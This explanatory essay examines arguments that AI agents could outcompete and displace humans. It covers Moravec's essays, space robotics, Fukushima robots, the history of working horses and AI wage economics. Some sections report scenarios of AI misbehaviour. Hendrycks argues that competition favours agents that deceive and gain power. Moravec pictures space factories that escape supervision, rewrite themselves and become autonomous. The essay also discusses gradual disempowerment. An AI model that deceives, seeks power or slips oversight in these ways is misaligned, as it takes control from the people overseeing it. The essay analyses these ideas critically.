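# Whether artificial agents would outcompete humans and then colonise the galaxy

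## The argument and the terms it uses

Artificial agents are machines or programs that pursue goals over many steps with little or no human direction. According to a long-standing argument, once such agents were about as clever as people, they would outcompete humans on Earth and then settle the galaxy without humans. The argument draws on economics, military rivalry and astronomy, and it does not require the agents to be hostile to humans. The roboticist Hans Moravec set out the whole argument in his essay *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978), while at Stanford's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory.

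Parts of the argument are older. Samuel Butler wrote in *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863), a letter to a New Zealand newspaper, that people were creating their own successors as rulers of the earth, though machines still needed human help to reproduce. The statistician I. J. Good reasoned in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

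### Moravec's steps

Put in order, the 1978 argument runs as follows.

1. Computers come to match the human brain at an ever lower price, and human ability is no ceiling for them.
2. People survive in space, on other planets and on the sea floor only inside massive machinery. Intelligent machines need no air, food or shielding there, so they do the same work for less (Moravec set the one billion dollars spent on the Viking landers on Mars against Apollo's forty billion).
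3. In ordinary work, too, machines cost less to make and keep than people do. They do not tire, and engineers can build each one for its job. In time a cheap machine can replace a person in any situation.
4. A society that refuses such machines falls to its rivals' armies or to their trade.
5. Robot factories in the asteroids build more robot factories, and need fewer and fewer people to run them.
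6. The machines redesign themselves, surpass human intelligence and expand into the universe, leaving humans behind.

Moravec supported the opening forecast with arithmetic. He counted 40 billion neurons in a brain, each able to switch a thousand times a second, which gives 40 trillion bits a second. The PDP-10, a computer that many researchers then used, managed about 10 million. That makes the brain four million times more powerful, which Moravec rounded to about a million. A second estimate, based on programs that imitate the retina, seemed to agree only because Moravec wrote that 10,000 operations a second make 3 million an hour, when they make 36 million. The correct figure makes the second estimate about ten times higher. He estimated that the price of computing fell tenfold every five years, so the error changes the forecast by only about five years.

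Software was harder to forecast. Moravec pointed out that considerable intelligence had evolved separately in octopuses, birds and mammals, and inferred that it does not depend on a freak event. He extrapolated from the pace of evolution to predict "truly smart machines by 2010". In a later talk, *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), he moved the date for robots that reason like humans to 2030–2040. A delay does not weaken the argument, because none of its steps depends on a particular date, but a permanent stall in progress would. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) finds that several recent accounts of humans gradually losing power to AI also assume uninterrupted progress.

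The steps call for different kinds of evidence. Whether machines can match brains and whether they do better than people in hostile places are empirical questions, and the record of actual missions helps answer the second. Replacement in ordinary work is an economic question because it depends on relative prices as well as ability. A machine that does a job as well as a worker but costs twice as much won't replace the worker. The claim that societies which refuse would be defeated is partly economic and partly military, and it assumes that enough firms and governments would rather win than keep what they would have to give up to win. For the asteroid factories, the engineering question is whether a factory can copy itself faster than it wears out, and the economic question is who would pay for the first one.

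The essay is weakest on the final expansion, which depends mainly on motives. Moravec starts from machines that are "our obedient and able slaves". He then warns that even benevolent machines threaten human existence, because they are "alternative inhabitants of our ecological niche". This is a reason to expect people to lose their livelihoods, but not to expect obedient machines to set off for the stars on their own initiative. If they go because their owners send them, humans are still choosing where civilisation goes.

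A later version of the argument tries to fill this gap with natural selection. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks argues that competition among companies and among armed forces will produce agents that automate human roles, deceive others and gain power, even if no designer wants this. Where agents vary and compete, those that look after their own interests tend to persist, and over time they make up more of the population. The reasoning is sound, but it assumes that owners do not remove self-serving agents faster than competition favours them. Hendrycks proposes countermeasures, including designing agents' motivations carefully and creating institutions that reward cooperation, so he evidently thinks people could resist this pressure.

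### Machines as heirs

Moravec welcomed this prospect. He called the machines humanity's "intellectual, but not genetic, progeny" and was confident that they would take along everything people consider important, including the information in human minds and genes, from which they could recreate a human community if the occasion arose. He argued that people already die and live on only through their children and their culture, so they should be glad to see that culture become as robust as possible. Readers who would rather not be "upstaged by our creations" could, he suggested, become machines themselves. He dismissed genetic engineering as "building robots out of protein", a poor material away from Earth, and brain transplants into artificial bodies because the brain's intelligence would stay fixed. He favoured a procedure he called transmigration, in which a robot surgeon models a clump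 of about 100 neurons on a computer and gives the conscious patient a button that switches between the clump and its simulation. Once the patient is satisfied that there is no difference, the surgeon removes the clump and starts on the next, until the whole mind runs on the machine. The patient could then think a thousand times faster, make copies of their mind and merge memories with other people.

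The alternative offers only a partial escape, because Moravec expected the transferred minds to swap so many memories and skills that "the very concept of you" would grow fuzzy, and larger, communal egos would take its place. His contentment with the main outcome also rests on a prediction in his later book *Robot* (Moravec, 1999) that intelligent machines, as children of our minds, would "share our goals and values". If Hendrycks is right about what competition selects for, the machines might share few of them.

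In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for one in which competition between actors takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. He deliberately leaves open whether such a future would be good. A chosen future can still include competition, such as between businesses under rules that somebody set up on purpose.

### Three claims that often travel together

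The argument moves from "machines can do the work" to "machines inherit the universe" quickly enough to hide two joins. Three separate claims are involved:

- Substitution: machines do tasks in place of people.
- Victory of owners: people, firms and states that own such machines beat those that do not.
- Displacement: humans lose control of resources and decisions to artificial agents.

Displacement means more than unemployment. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes its end point as humans being "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". The paper distinguishes this from the more familiar worry that AI will concentrate power in a small group of humans, which would be an extreme case of owners winning. In what it calls relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps richer than now, but their share of economic decisions shrinks.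 In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs while the economy booms, because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

In his 1994 talk, Moravec himself described a case where substitution and the victory of owners both hold but displacement fails. Robots run farming and manufacturing, and the owners of the robot companies grow rich. Everyone else lives by selling services to other people and runs short of money. But robots can't vote, and people without robots greatly outnumber those who own them. The majority votes to tax the robot companies and pay itself pensions, lowering the retirement age in stages "towards birth". Laws written into the companies' software keep them obedient, and other companies are ready to suppress any that go rogue. Humans still decide how the money is spent, though almost none of them work.

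So displacement does not follow logically from the other two claims. But Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to doubt that Moravec's arrangement would last. In their view, states and markets have served people tolerably well because both depended on people as workers and taxpayers. A state that relies on taxes from AI profits has little incentive to keep its citizens represented, and companies that gain from automation can spend some of that gain on changing policy and public opinion. Moravec's pensioners keep the vote, but they no longer have labour or taxes to withhold. He would presumably rely on the built-in laws, so his arrangement would depend heavily on getting those laws right and keeping them in force.

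In the 1994 version, displacement still happens eventually, but away from Earth. High taxes and the need for hazardous research push companies to put laboratories in space. Some parent companies fail, and their space divisions carry on without customers, taxes or voters, rewriting themselves freely. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, archived in Elon University's predictions database, Moravec called the result "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". In this account, people lose control because supervision lapses, and job losses play little part.

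### Who is steering

A person may steer a machine in a dangerous place from a distance (remote control), or the machine may choose its own actions (autonomy). The difference is important to Moravec's case. A remotely controlled robot on the sea floor shows that a metal body copes there better than a human one, but it does not show that the human mind has become dispensable, because a person is still deciding what the robot does.

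NASA's *Autonomous Systems Taxonomy* (2018) defines autonomy as the ability of a system to achieve goals while operating independently of external control, and distinguishes it from both automation and AI. An automated machine can repeat a fixed routine without choosing anything. Autonomy also differs from capability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) contrasts a program that runs calculations in the background all day without supervision with an agent that has many tools but stops to ask its user for feedback. The agent is less autonomous even though it can do more.

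Most real systems lie between the poles. For weapons, the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) gives the usual scale. With a human "in the loop", the weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. With a human "on the loop", the weapon selects and engages targets while an operator watches and can halt it. With a human "out of the loop", it does both without further intervention. The scale measures the operator's role, not the machine's sophistication. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. It can carry out an entire mission by itself, yet in 2023 Anduril's chief executive said that an operator still made the final decision to attack. A change of orders could move the same drone to a different class.

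### Economic and astronomical terms

Comparative advantage means being able to make something while giving up less of other goods than a trading partner would, even if the partner is better at making everything. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write ten reports or dig two ditches, and a person can write one report or dig one ditch. The machine gives up five reports for each ditch it digs and the person gives up only one, so both can gain if the person digs and they trade. But the person may still not earn enough to live on. In a competitive market the wage equals the marginal product of labour, the extra output from one more unit of work. If ten workers bring in 100 tonnes of grain and eleven bring in 104, the marginal product is four tonnes. In theory, this wage can fall below the subsistence wage, the lowest on which a worker can stay alive.

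The labour share is the part of total income paid for work. The rest goes to owners of capital and land. Kulveit and colleagues say the labour share has been around 60 percent in the United States for over a century. The automation rate is the share of test projects in which judges find an AI's work at least as good as a paid professional's. The economist Robin Hanson uses "em" to mean a working computer emulation of a particular human brain, much like what Moravec's surgery would produce.

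The steps beyond Earth involve self-replicating factories, which can make copies of themselves from local materials. A factory's closure is the fraction of its own parts, by mass, that it can make without imports. A 100-tonne factory that needs ten tonnes from Earth for each copy has a closure of 90 percent. Doubling time is how long a growing quantity takes to double. Moravec's condition for growth was that factories reproduce faster than they wear out. If each factory builds *r* copies a year on average and a fraction *w* wears out each year, their number doubles about every 0.69/(*r* − *w*) years. With *r* at 0.5 and *w* at 0.1, the doubling time is 1.7 years, and one factory becomes a thousand in about seventeen years.

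A von Neumann probe, named after the mathematician John von Neumann, is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself at each star it reaches and sends them on to other stars. If one civilisation could fill the galaxy this way, earlier civilisations could have done so too. The Hart-Tipler argument, named after Michael Hart and Frank Tipler, is that the absence of alien probes here means there are no civilisations that could have sent them.

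## Robots and astronauts on the Moon and Mars

Space should be where machines can most easily outcompete humans. Moravec compared the cost of Viking, one billion dollars, with Apollo's forty billion. He argued only that, if Viking's two landers had "been as capable as humans", their several years on Mars would have taught scientists much more about it than Apollo taught them about the Moon. In fact, the landers could not move from where they touched down. The machines' lower cost is fairly easy to explain, but whether a machine can do an astronaut's work once it arrives is much less settled.

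### Why a living crew costs so much

A crew needs air and a cabin strong enough to hold it in against a vacuum. At sea-level pressure, air pushes on each square metre of wall with a force equal to the weight of about ten tonnes. Each astronaut uses almost a kilogram of oxygen and a few litres of water a day, plus food. These supplies are a small load for a week on the Moon, but they come to several tonnes per person for a Mars trip of two to three years. Recycling equipment reduces that load, but it has mass of its own and needs spare parts. To work outside, the crew needs pressurised suits. NASA's *Artemis IV* describes the suit for its next Moon landing as "a one-person spacecraft". Radiation is also much stronger beyond Earth's magnetic field, and the usual protection is to put more material between it and the crew.

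The return journey, which a rover need not make, multiplies all of this. To change its speed by Δ*v*, a rocket whose exhaust leaves the engine at speed *u* must start with e^(Δ*v*/*u*) kilograms for every kilogram left at the end of the burn. Climbing from the Moon's surface into orbit requires a speed change of about 1.9 kilometres a second, and a typical engine's exhaust leaves at about 3.1, so the factor is 1.85. Landing requires about the same speed change, so each kilogram that returns to lunar orbit requires about 3.4 kilograms at the start of the descent, before counting tanks and engines. Reaching orbit from the surface of Mars takes roughly twice the speed change, which raises the factor for the climb alone to about 3.6.

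### Crawford's case for astronauts

*Dispelling the myth of robotic efficiency* (Crawford, 2012) makes the fullest case for the other side. Ian Crawford, a planetary scientist at Birkbeck College London, was responding to astronomers who expected robots to become so capable and cheap that human explorers could not compete. He argued that the record suggested the opposite.

Some of his evidence compares distances travelled and samples returned. In December 1972 the Apollo 17 astronauts covered 35.7 kilometres of the Moon in three days, while the Mars rover Opportunity took eight years to cover 34.4. The Apollo missions brought back 382 kilograms of rock and soil from over 2,000 places, compared with 0.32 kilograms from three places for three Soviet robots. China's Chang'e 5 and Chang'e 6 missions have since added about 3.7 kilograms, bringing the robots' total to about a hundredth of Apollo's.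 No mission has yet returned a sample from Mars.

Crawford also compared how fast people and robots work. Steve Squyres, who led the science team for Opportunity and its twin Spirit, wrote that a person could do in under a minute most of what the rovers did in a perfect Martian day, which Crawford turned into a ratio of about 1,500 to one. In a more careful test at Haughton crater in the Canadian Arctic, researchers compared a person in a spacesuit with a rover that operators steered from California. They concluded that people could be 10 to 100 times as productive per unit of time as future robots controlled from Earth.

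The gap in scientific papers is similar. Apollo crews spent a total of 12.5 days on the Moon, only 3.4 of them outside the lander. By the end of 2011, the rovers Spirit and Opportunity had spent a combined 5,162 days on Mars. Apollo had produced over a thousand times as many papers per day on the surface as the rovers had.

Crawford accepted that astronauts cost more than robots, but thought the difference was smaller than it looks. In 2011 dollars, Apollo cost about $175 billion and the Curiosity rover $2.5 billion, a ratio of 70. Apollo visited six sites and Curiosity only one, so the ratio per site is about 12. Mars rovers were also becoming more expensive, from $374 million for Pathfinder in 1997 to $982 million for Spirit and Opportunity together and $2.5 billion for Curiosity. He attributed the increase to the terrain. Useful rovers have to be large, because even "a hyperintelligent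 rover the size of a matchbox" would get stuck at the first rock as big as an orange.

### Papers per day and papers per dollar

Crawford concluded that human missions are two to three orders of magnitude more efficient at exploration tasks and only one to two orders more expensive. But this compares a rate of work with a total cost and ignores how long each side works. Moravec was relying on that duration when he mentioned the landers' long stay. Apollo astronauts spent 3.4 days outside, or about 4,900 minutes. By Squyres's rule of thumb, that time was worth at least 4,900 perfect rover days, or twice that if both moonwalkers count separately. Spirit and Opportunity had together worked slightly more than 4,900 days by the end of 2011, though not all of them were perfect.

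The same correction applies to the papers. If Apollo produced a thousand times as many papers per day as the two rovers, and the rovers worked 413 times as many days, then Apollo produced only about 2.4 times as many papers in total, though it cost 178 times as much. The table gives the result. Its last two rows are calculated from the rows above them and from Apollo's science budget.

| | Apollo | Spirit and Opportunity |
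|---|---|---|
| Days on the surface, to the end of 2011 | 12.5 | 5,162 |
| Cost in 2011 dollars | 175 billion | 0.98 billion |
| Papers per day (rovers = 1) | over 1,000 | 1 |
| Papers per dollar of total cost (Apollo = 1) | 1 | up to about 70 |
| Papers per dollar, counting only Apollo's science budget (rovers = 1) | at least 1.1 | 1 |

These figures are rough. The rovers' cost covers only their first 90 days of operations, and researchers had been publishing papers on Apollo's samples for four decades. Even if Apollo's daily lead were three thousand to one, the rovers would still be ahead by more than twenty to one on total cost.

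The last row reflects Crawford's best argument. The United States paid for Apollo for geopolitical reasons, and adding science cost only 387 million dollars in 1972 money, or 2.09 billion in 2011 dollars. Scientists should join a flight if someone else has already paid for it. That is sensible advice for scientists, but it does little to answer Moravec's argument, because his machines compete with people for the whole job, and so the whole cost of keeping people in space counts against humans.

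### What rovers now do without help

Much of a Mars rover's slowness comes from waiting for instructions. Mars is on average 225 million kilometres away, and a radio signal takes 12.5 minutes to cover that distance. In December 2025 the distance was 362 million kilometres, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, and the delay about twenty minutes. A driver on Earth would see a dangerous rock twenty minutes late, and the order to stop would take another twenty to arrive. The Perseverance rover's best day of driving, in June 2025, took it 411.7 metres in about 4 hours and 24 minutes, as JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025) reports. At that pace it would travel about 60 metres before the order arrived. (JPL is NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which operates the rover.)

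A signal takes under three seconds to travel to the Moon and back, so people can steer rovers there from Earth. Soviet operators did this with Lunokhod 2 in 1973 and covered 39 kilometres in less than five months. On Mars, Perseverance took five and a half years to drive 45.22 kilometres, which gave it the off-world driving record in October 2026, according to collectSPACE's *Perseverance Mars rover sets record for distance driven on another world* (2026). Perseverance was still much faster than Opportunity, which took almost fifteen years to go about as far. collectSPACE attributes the improvement largely to self-driving. Perseverance has covered more than 90 percent of its distance using its onboard navigation system, AutoNav, while an earlier version handled only about five percent of the driving for Spirit and Opportunity.

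According to Futurism's *NASA Now Letting Mars Rover Drive Autonomously*, AutoNav can spot obstacles only up to 50 feet (15 metres) away. It detects large rocks and steep slopes well, but early in the mission NASA's rover team explained that it could not detect sand, so people marked sandy areas on the rover's map as places to avoid. Spirit, an earlier rover, drove into sand in 2009 and never got out. Because of glare, the rover using AutoNav has to park by mid-afternoon if its route leads towards the Sun.

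People also planned the longer route, as a chain of waypoints usually no more than 100 metres apart. For the drives on 8 and 10 December 2025, an AI planned the route instead. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude studied orbital images and slope data, identified boulder fields and sand ripples, and plotted a continuous path around them. Engineers tested the commands on a virtual copy of the rover, checking over 500,000 variables, before sending them to Mars. The rover drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second.

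JPL says that the AI made the route "without the input of human route planners", but according to Anthropic, the drivers reviewed the plans and made minor changes. For example, photographs from the ground, which Claude had not seen, showed sand ripples beside a narrow corridor more clearly. The engineers expected the method to halve planning time. In the previous section's terms, this is substitution in one part of the job. An AI on Earth chose the waypoints and the rover found its own way between them, but people decided what the mission was for and could reject the plan.

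### What the Artemis crews will do

NASA is preparing to send people back to the Moon. Tech Briefs reports that Artemis III, planned for 2027, will practise docking with landers in Earth orbit, and that Artemis IV is due to land on the Moon in 2028. In October 2026 NASA was still revising the programme to improve its chances of meeting that date, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing*.

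Two Artemis IV astronauts will spend about a week near the Moon's south pole. In *What could the Artemis IV astronauts discover on the Moon?*, Stahl (2026) expects them to make at most four moonwalks of up to eight hours each, giving them at most 32 hours to explore an area about twice the size of Central Park. They will look for pieces of the Moon's original crust and collect rocks that could show whether a burst of asteroids struck the Moon and Earth about four billion years ago. If they can reach a crater floor that sunlight never reaches, they will take vacuum-sealed samples of soil that may hold ice. NASA also wants crews on this mission or the next to set up three instruments, including one that measures moonquakes.

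Crawford lists choosing rocks, bringing them home and setting up equipment among the things that people do better than robots. However, a geology team on Earth will map the best stops and write the list of tasks in advance, so the astronauts will use their own judgement within a plan. Machines can work on such plans too. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity*, a 2016 paper, suggested that a robot might one day, "perhaps soon", produce as much value per hour on a planet's surface as a person, for far less money. It also argued that crews would still speed up building and industry in space.

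Science is also only part of the programme's purpose. Stahl describes it as building towards a lunar base, perhaps by the mid-2030s. If a government wants its citizens to live on the Moon, a robot cannot take their place, however cheap or clever it is. Moravec's cost comparison applies to work for which it does not matter whether a human or a robot does it.

### Robots inside Fukushima Daiichi

Strong radiation damages electronics as well as living cells, although Moravec wrote that space probes work "unimpaired by vacuum, radiation and temperature extremes". It traps electric charge in the insulating layers of transistors, which eventually stop switching properly, and it spoils camera images. In 2017 the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had to pull a cleaning robot out of a wrecked reactor at its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant after about two hours because radiation was darkening the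 picture from the robot's camera.

Three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant melted down after the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011, leaving about 880 tonnes of radioactive debris, according to Xinhua's *日本福岛核事故反应堆压力容器底部存在约3米大洞* (2026). Jiji Press' *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* (2026) reports that fifteen years later TEPCO had removed about 0.9 grams. That is about a billionth of the total, although these were trial samples taken before any attempt at bulk removal. In October 2026 TEPCO put a robotic arm into the No. 2 reactor to cut away rails and cables with water jets and to collect images for designing new equipment. This work should take about half a year, and the next round of removal will probably yield several grams. Tiny drones filmed the damage in the No. 3 reactor in March 2026, and TEPCO plans large-scale removal there in fiscal 2037 at the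 earliest.

TEPCO is also emptying the No. 2 reactor's spent fuel pool. Radiation beside the pool reaches 3 to 5 millisieverts an hour, according to Jiji Press' *N-Fuel Removal from Fukushima No. 2 Reactor Pool Begins* (2026). A worker there would reach the usual annual limit of 20 millisieverts in four to seven hours, so TEPCO operates the crane by remote control. By mid-August it had removed seven of 587 fuel assemblies, and it hopes to finish by the end of fiscal 2028, as The Japan Times' *Tepco begins removal of radioactive spent fuel from Fukushima No. 2 reactor* (2026) reports. The assemblies are standard objects in a pool, so the crane can lift them out one by one, but the melted fuel is mixed with wreckage that engineers are still mapping.

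Difficult access, the need for tools that can survive and the danger of spreading contamination each slow progress more than a lack of intelligence does, since people steer many of these machines from nearby with almost no delay. *日 후쿠시마 원전 폐로에 'AI 로봇' 투입* (Kim, 2026) cites a Nikkei report that the Japanese government and TEPCO nevertheless plan to form a consortium on AI-controlled robots by the end of the year. Candidates include survey drones and arms that cut and remove pipes. These might work faster than remotely controlled robots, but they would face the same radiation.

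### How much depends on intelligence

A person was in control on both sides of the Haughton test, so it roughly separates the effect of intelligence from that of hardware. The rover was still 10 to 100 times less productive, which suggests that its body, senses and controls held it back. If Squyres's ratio of 1,500 is anywhere near right, a Mars rover's limited intelligence and long waits for instructions account for a further factor of 15 to 150. His figure was a casual estimate, so only its rough size is meaningful.

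Perseverance's record fits the lower end of that range. It has averaged about 23 metres per Martian day, and its longest drive in one day is 412 metres, so it could go perhaps eighteen times as far with its existing motors if it drove that far every day. It also stops to drill and examine rocks. A more intelligent rover would still have to make some of those stops, but it could decide on the spot which rocks were worth examining. Better AI could therefore make today's rovers many times more productive, and the AI-planned drives are a small step in that direction.

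The rest of the gap depends on hardware. A rover needs stronger motors and better hands to match an astronaut at fieldwork, and a rocket to bring its samples home. AI can help design this hardware, but engineers still have to build and test it, and good opportunities to launch to Mars come only about every 26 months. More capable machines also cost more. Crawford cites an estimate of $6.5 billion for a robotic mission to bring back samples from Mars, and plans for such missions generally assumed they would return at most half a kilogram. A lander as capable as Moravec imagined would still save the cost of keeping a crew alive, but it would probably cost more than Viking did.

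## Working horses and the value of human labour

People on Earth don't need cabins or pressure suits, so machines have to do ordinary work more cheaply than people to outcompete them. Moravec expected that to happen in every job. Something close to it happened to American working horses in the twentieth century, and economists still disagree about whether it could happen to people.

### How tractors replaced horses

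For most of the nineteenth century, new machines created more work for horses. Railways replaced stagecoaches, but people still needed horses to carry passengers and goods to and from the stations. Brynjolfsson and McAfee report in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* that the number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million. Anyone extrapolating from that growth would have expected demand for horses to last.

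The internal combustion engine ended this growth. The US horse population fell by about 85 percent between 1910 and 1960. The number of horses and mules on farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 and was below 3 million by 1960, according to *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001). Tractors supplied 11 percent of the pulling power on farms in 1920, 65 percent in 1940 and 97 percent in 1960.

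The change took decades because early tractors were poor substitutes. The huge machines of the 1900s could plough, but they couldn't work between rows of growing crops. The Farmall, a general-purpose tractor that could, went on sale in 1924. Rubber tyres, which made tractors much better at hauling, followed in 1932. As late as 1940, 53 percent of farms had horses or mules but no tractor, and fewer than 5 percent had a tractor but no horses or mules.

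Once a tractor could do the same jobs, a horse's work was no longer worth the cost of keeping the horse, even though horses were no worse at pulling than before. Each horse ate the produce of about three acres of cropland a year and needed someone to look after it. Olmstead and Rhode cite an official estimate that by 1944 tractors were saving farmers 760 million hours a year in animal care alone. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, but that was not enough to make horses worth keeping.

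### Leontief's forecast

The economist Wassily Leontief, who won the Nobel prize in 1973, thought workers faced a future similar to that of working horses. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), he used horses to show how productivity figures can mislead. While tractors were replacing horses, the harvest per horse went up, so horses seemed to become more productive just as farmers were getting rid of them. He also noted that the working week in American manufacturing had shrunk from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s and then stopped shrinking. Workers had been taking part of the gains from machinery as leisure. Now that they had stopped, he expected machinery to cause involuntary unemployment instead. In 1983 he wrote that the role of humans in production was "bound to diminish in the same way" as that of horses.

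US unemployment had passed 10 percent in 1982, which seemed to support Leontief's forecast. But it later fell, reaching its lowest level in half a century by 2019, and real wages did not collapse. Leontief's forecast was wrong for the few decades that followed it. This doesn't settle the longer-term question, because horses also prospered through a century of new machinery before a general substitute for them arrived, and the computers of 1983 were not a general substitute for people.

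Leontief thought the analogy was incomplete. He wrote that people can reason and vote, and he wanted them to vote for a shorter working week and for policies to support family incomes.

### Comparative advantage and the ten-cent worker

The usual reply to the horse analogy is that people will always have a comparative advantage in something. The machine in the earlier example could write ten reports or dig two ditches in an hour, and the person could write one report or dig one ditch. Suppose that both work for eight hours and eight ditches are needed. If the machine digs them, it spends four hours digging and writes 40 reports in the other four. The person writes eight, making 48 in all. If the person digs the ditches, the machine can write for all eight hours and produce 80 reports. That is 32 more reports in the same hours, even though the machine is better at both jobs. Both sides gain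 if the person receives between one and five reports for each ditch.

The machine's time is valuable here because there is only one machine. Now suppose anybody can hire another copy for ten cents an hour. A report then costs one cent and a ditch five cents. The person takes an hour to dig a ditch, so no employer will pay them more than five cents an hour. Digging is still the right choice, because an hour of writing would produce only one report, worth one cent. The person has specialised correctly and captured all the gains from trade, and earns 40 cents in an eight-hour day. Even if the machine were only as fast as the person, nobody would pay the person more than ten cents an hour, which is still far too little to live on unless food and housing become equally cheap.

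The ten-cent figure comes from *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*, an essay about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any job a person can. The figure is a guess based on how much calculation a human brain does. The essay's main point is that two familiar economic principles lead to opposite predictions about the price of AI labour. When a population grows, people find new useful work, so labour keeps its value. When demand for a manufactured good grows, factories expand and the price falls. AGI would be both a workforce and a manufactured good. If new uses for it appeared faster than factories could make chips and robots, an hour of AI work would stay expensive and people could earn a decent living alongside it. If production outpaced new uses, wages would fall towards the cost of running a machine.

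In *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, the writer Maxwell Tabarrok argued that less skilled workers grew much richer over the past three centuries, even though they had to compete with a fast-growing number of people who were better than them at everything. This is a good answer to the claim that better workers must make worse ones unemployable. But skilled people's time stays expensive because each of them takes about twenty years to raise and educate. The precedent would apply to AI only if AI labour stayed expensive too.

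### Barnett's argument about wages

Matthew Barnett made a more general case in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. He starts from a standard formula for an economy's output:

Y = A · L^a · K^b · W^c

*L* is labour, *K* is capital such as factories and roads, and *W* is land, or anything else that investment cannot increase. *A* is the level of technology. The exponents are positive and add up to 1, so doubling all three inputs doubles output. The wage, being the marginal product of labour, is the derivative of output with respect to *L*:

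wage = a · A · L^(a−1) · K^b · W^c

Since *a* is less than 1, the exponent on *L* is negative, and adding workers lowers the wage. If AIs can do everything people can, deploying them has the same effect as adding workers.

Barnett doesn't put numbers on the exponents. Suppose *a* is 0.6, *b* is 0.3 and *c* is 0.1, and AI multiplies the labour supply by 100. If capital stays the same, the wage is multiplied by 100^(−0.4), which lowers it to about 16 percent of its old level. If capital also grows a hundredfold, the factor is 100^(−0.4) × 100^(0.3), or 100^(−0.1), and the wage drops to about 63 percent.

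| With 100 times the labour | Capital unchanged | Capital also 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | 16 times larger | 63 times larger |
| Wage | 16% of old level | 63% of old level |
| Rise in *A* that would restore the wage | 6.3-fold | 1.6-fold |
| Rent on land | 16 times higher | 63 times higher |

The middle column shows the short-run danger that AIs could multiply faster than the equipment they need. Barnett notes that the world's computing power routinely doubles every few years, while doubling the American railway network would be a monumental job. But AIs could also build equipment and do research, so *K* and *A* would grow as well. Barnett thinks wages could rise for many years after AGI arrives. The last column supports this, since productivity growth of 2 percent a year would produce a 1.6-fold rise in about 23 years.

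His pessimism is about the long run. Every further hundredfold increase in labour and capital requires another 1.6-fold rise in productivity to keep wages level, and technology can't improve for ever. Growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. When innovation slows, scarce land and energy lower wages, as scarce farmland did before the Industrial Revolution. Back then, hunger eventually stopped population growth, which kept wages from staying below subsistence. AIs need only power and hardware, so their numbers could keep growing after the wage was too low to feed a person.

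The rents in the table make matters worse for anyone without land, because in both columns an hour's wage rents only a hundredth as much land as it used to. Better technology doesn't change that ratio, since a rise in *A* raises wages and rents by the same proportion. It could still help by increasing the amount of food each acre produces.

Barnett puts the chance that human wages fall below subsistence at about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100. These odds are his own judgement and don't follow from the formula. They allow for laws that protect human workers, for customers who prefer people, and for a period in which few would trust AIs to govern or manage. He also stresses that low wages need not mean low welfare, because people could live comfortably on investments, government payments and charity. He is broadly optimistic that they would, though he doesn't rule out their losing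 their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) describes a similar path in more detail. Wages rise early in automation, then collapse as the economy nears full automation. They can recover if some work remains for people and enough capital builds up to make labour scarce again. If the supply of something essential, such as minerals, is fixed, growth stalls and wages collapse. Optimists and pessimists about the long run therefore disagree mostly about whether technology can keep overcoming the scarcity of land and materials.

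### Capital, votes and the difference from horses

Unlike horses, people can own property, which Brynjolfsson and McAfee consider a critical difference. People own all the private wealth in capitalist societies and could share it out to replace lost wages. In the last column of the table, humans would make up one worker in a hundred, and their pay would fall from 60 percent of output to 0.6 percent. But output would be 63 times larger, and the other 99.4 percent would go to whoever owned the AIs, the capital and the land. If people owned all of these in roughly equal shares, almost everyone would be much richer than before.

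People do not own equal shares of wealth now. Brynjolfsson and McAfee cite the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorer half of a society generally owns little more than 5 percent of its wealth. They also cite an estimate that the richest 1 percent held 48 percent of the world's wealth in 2014. They offer Alaska as a model for a remedy. The state invests part of its oil revenue in a fund and pays almost every resident a dividend, which was $1,884 in 2014. Alaskans voted for the fund by two to one. Brynjolfsson and McAfee add that people, unlike horses, can revolt.

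None of this contradicts Barnett, who was writing about wages. Whether low wages would make people poor depends on what they own, unless voters tax the owners, as Moravec's pensioners did.

### How closely AI can substitute for people

Tabarrok's second reply, *What About The Horses?* (2025), does challenge the wage forecast. He argues that Barnett's formula treats people and AIs as perfect substitutes, which would mean that one AI could replace the same number of people in every job. An AI that can replace 1,000 programmers but only two economists isn't a perfect substitute. In that case, more AIs would raise what each person can produce, because a person who does some economics frees an AI to write software.

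Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one group of workers can replace another. If it is 2, a 1 percent rise in one group's relative wage leads employers to use about 2 percent less of that group relative to the other. For perfect substitutes it is infinite. Tabarrok cites estimates of just under 2 between high-skilled and low-skilled workers, and thinks people and AIs are less alike than those two groups are.

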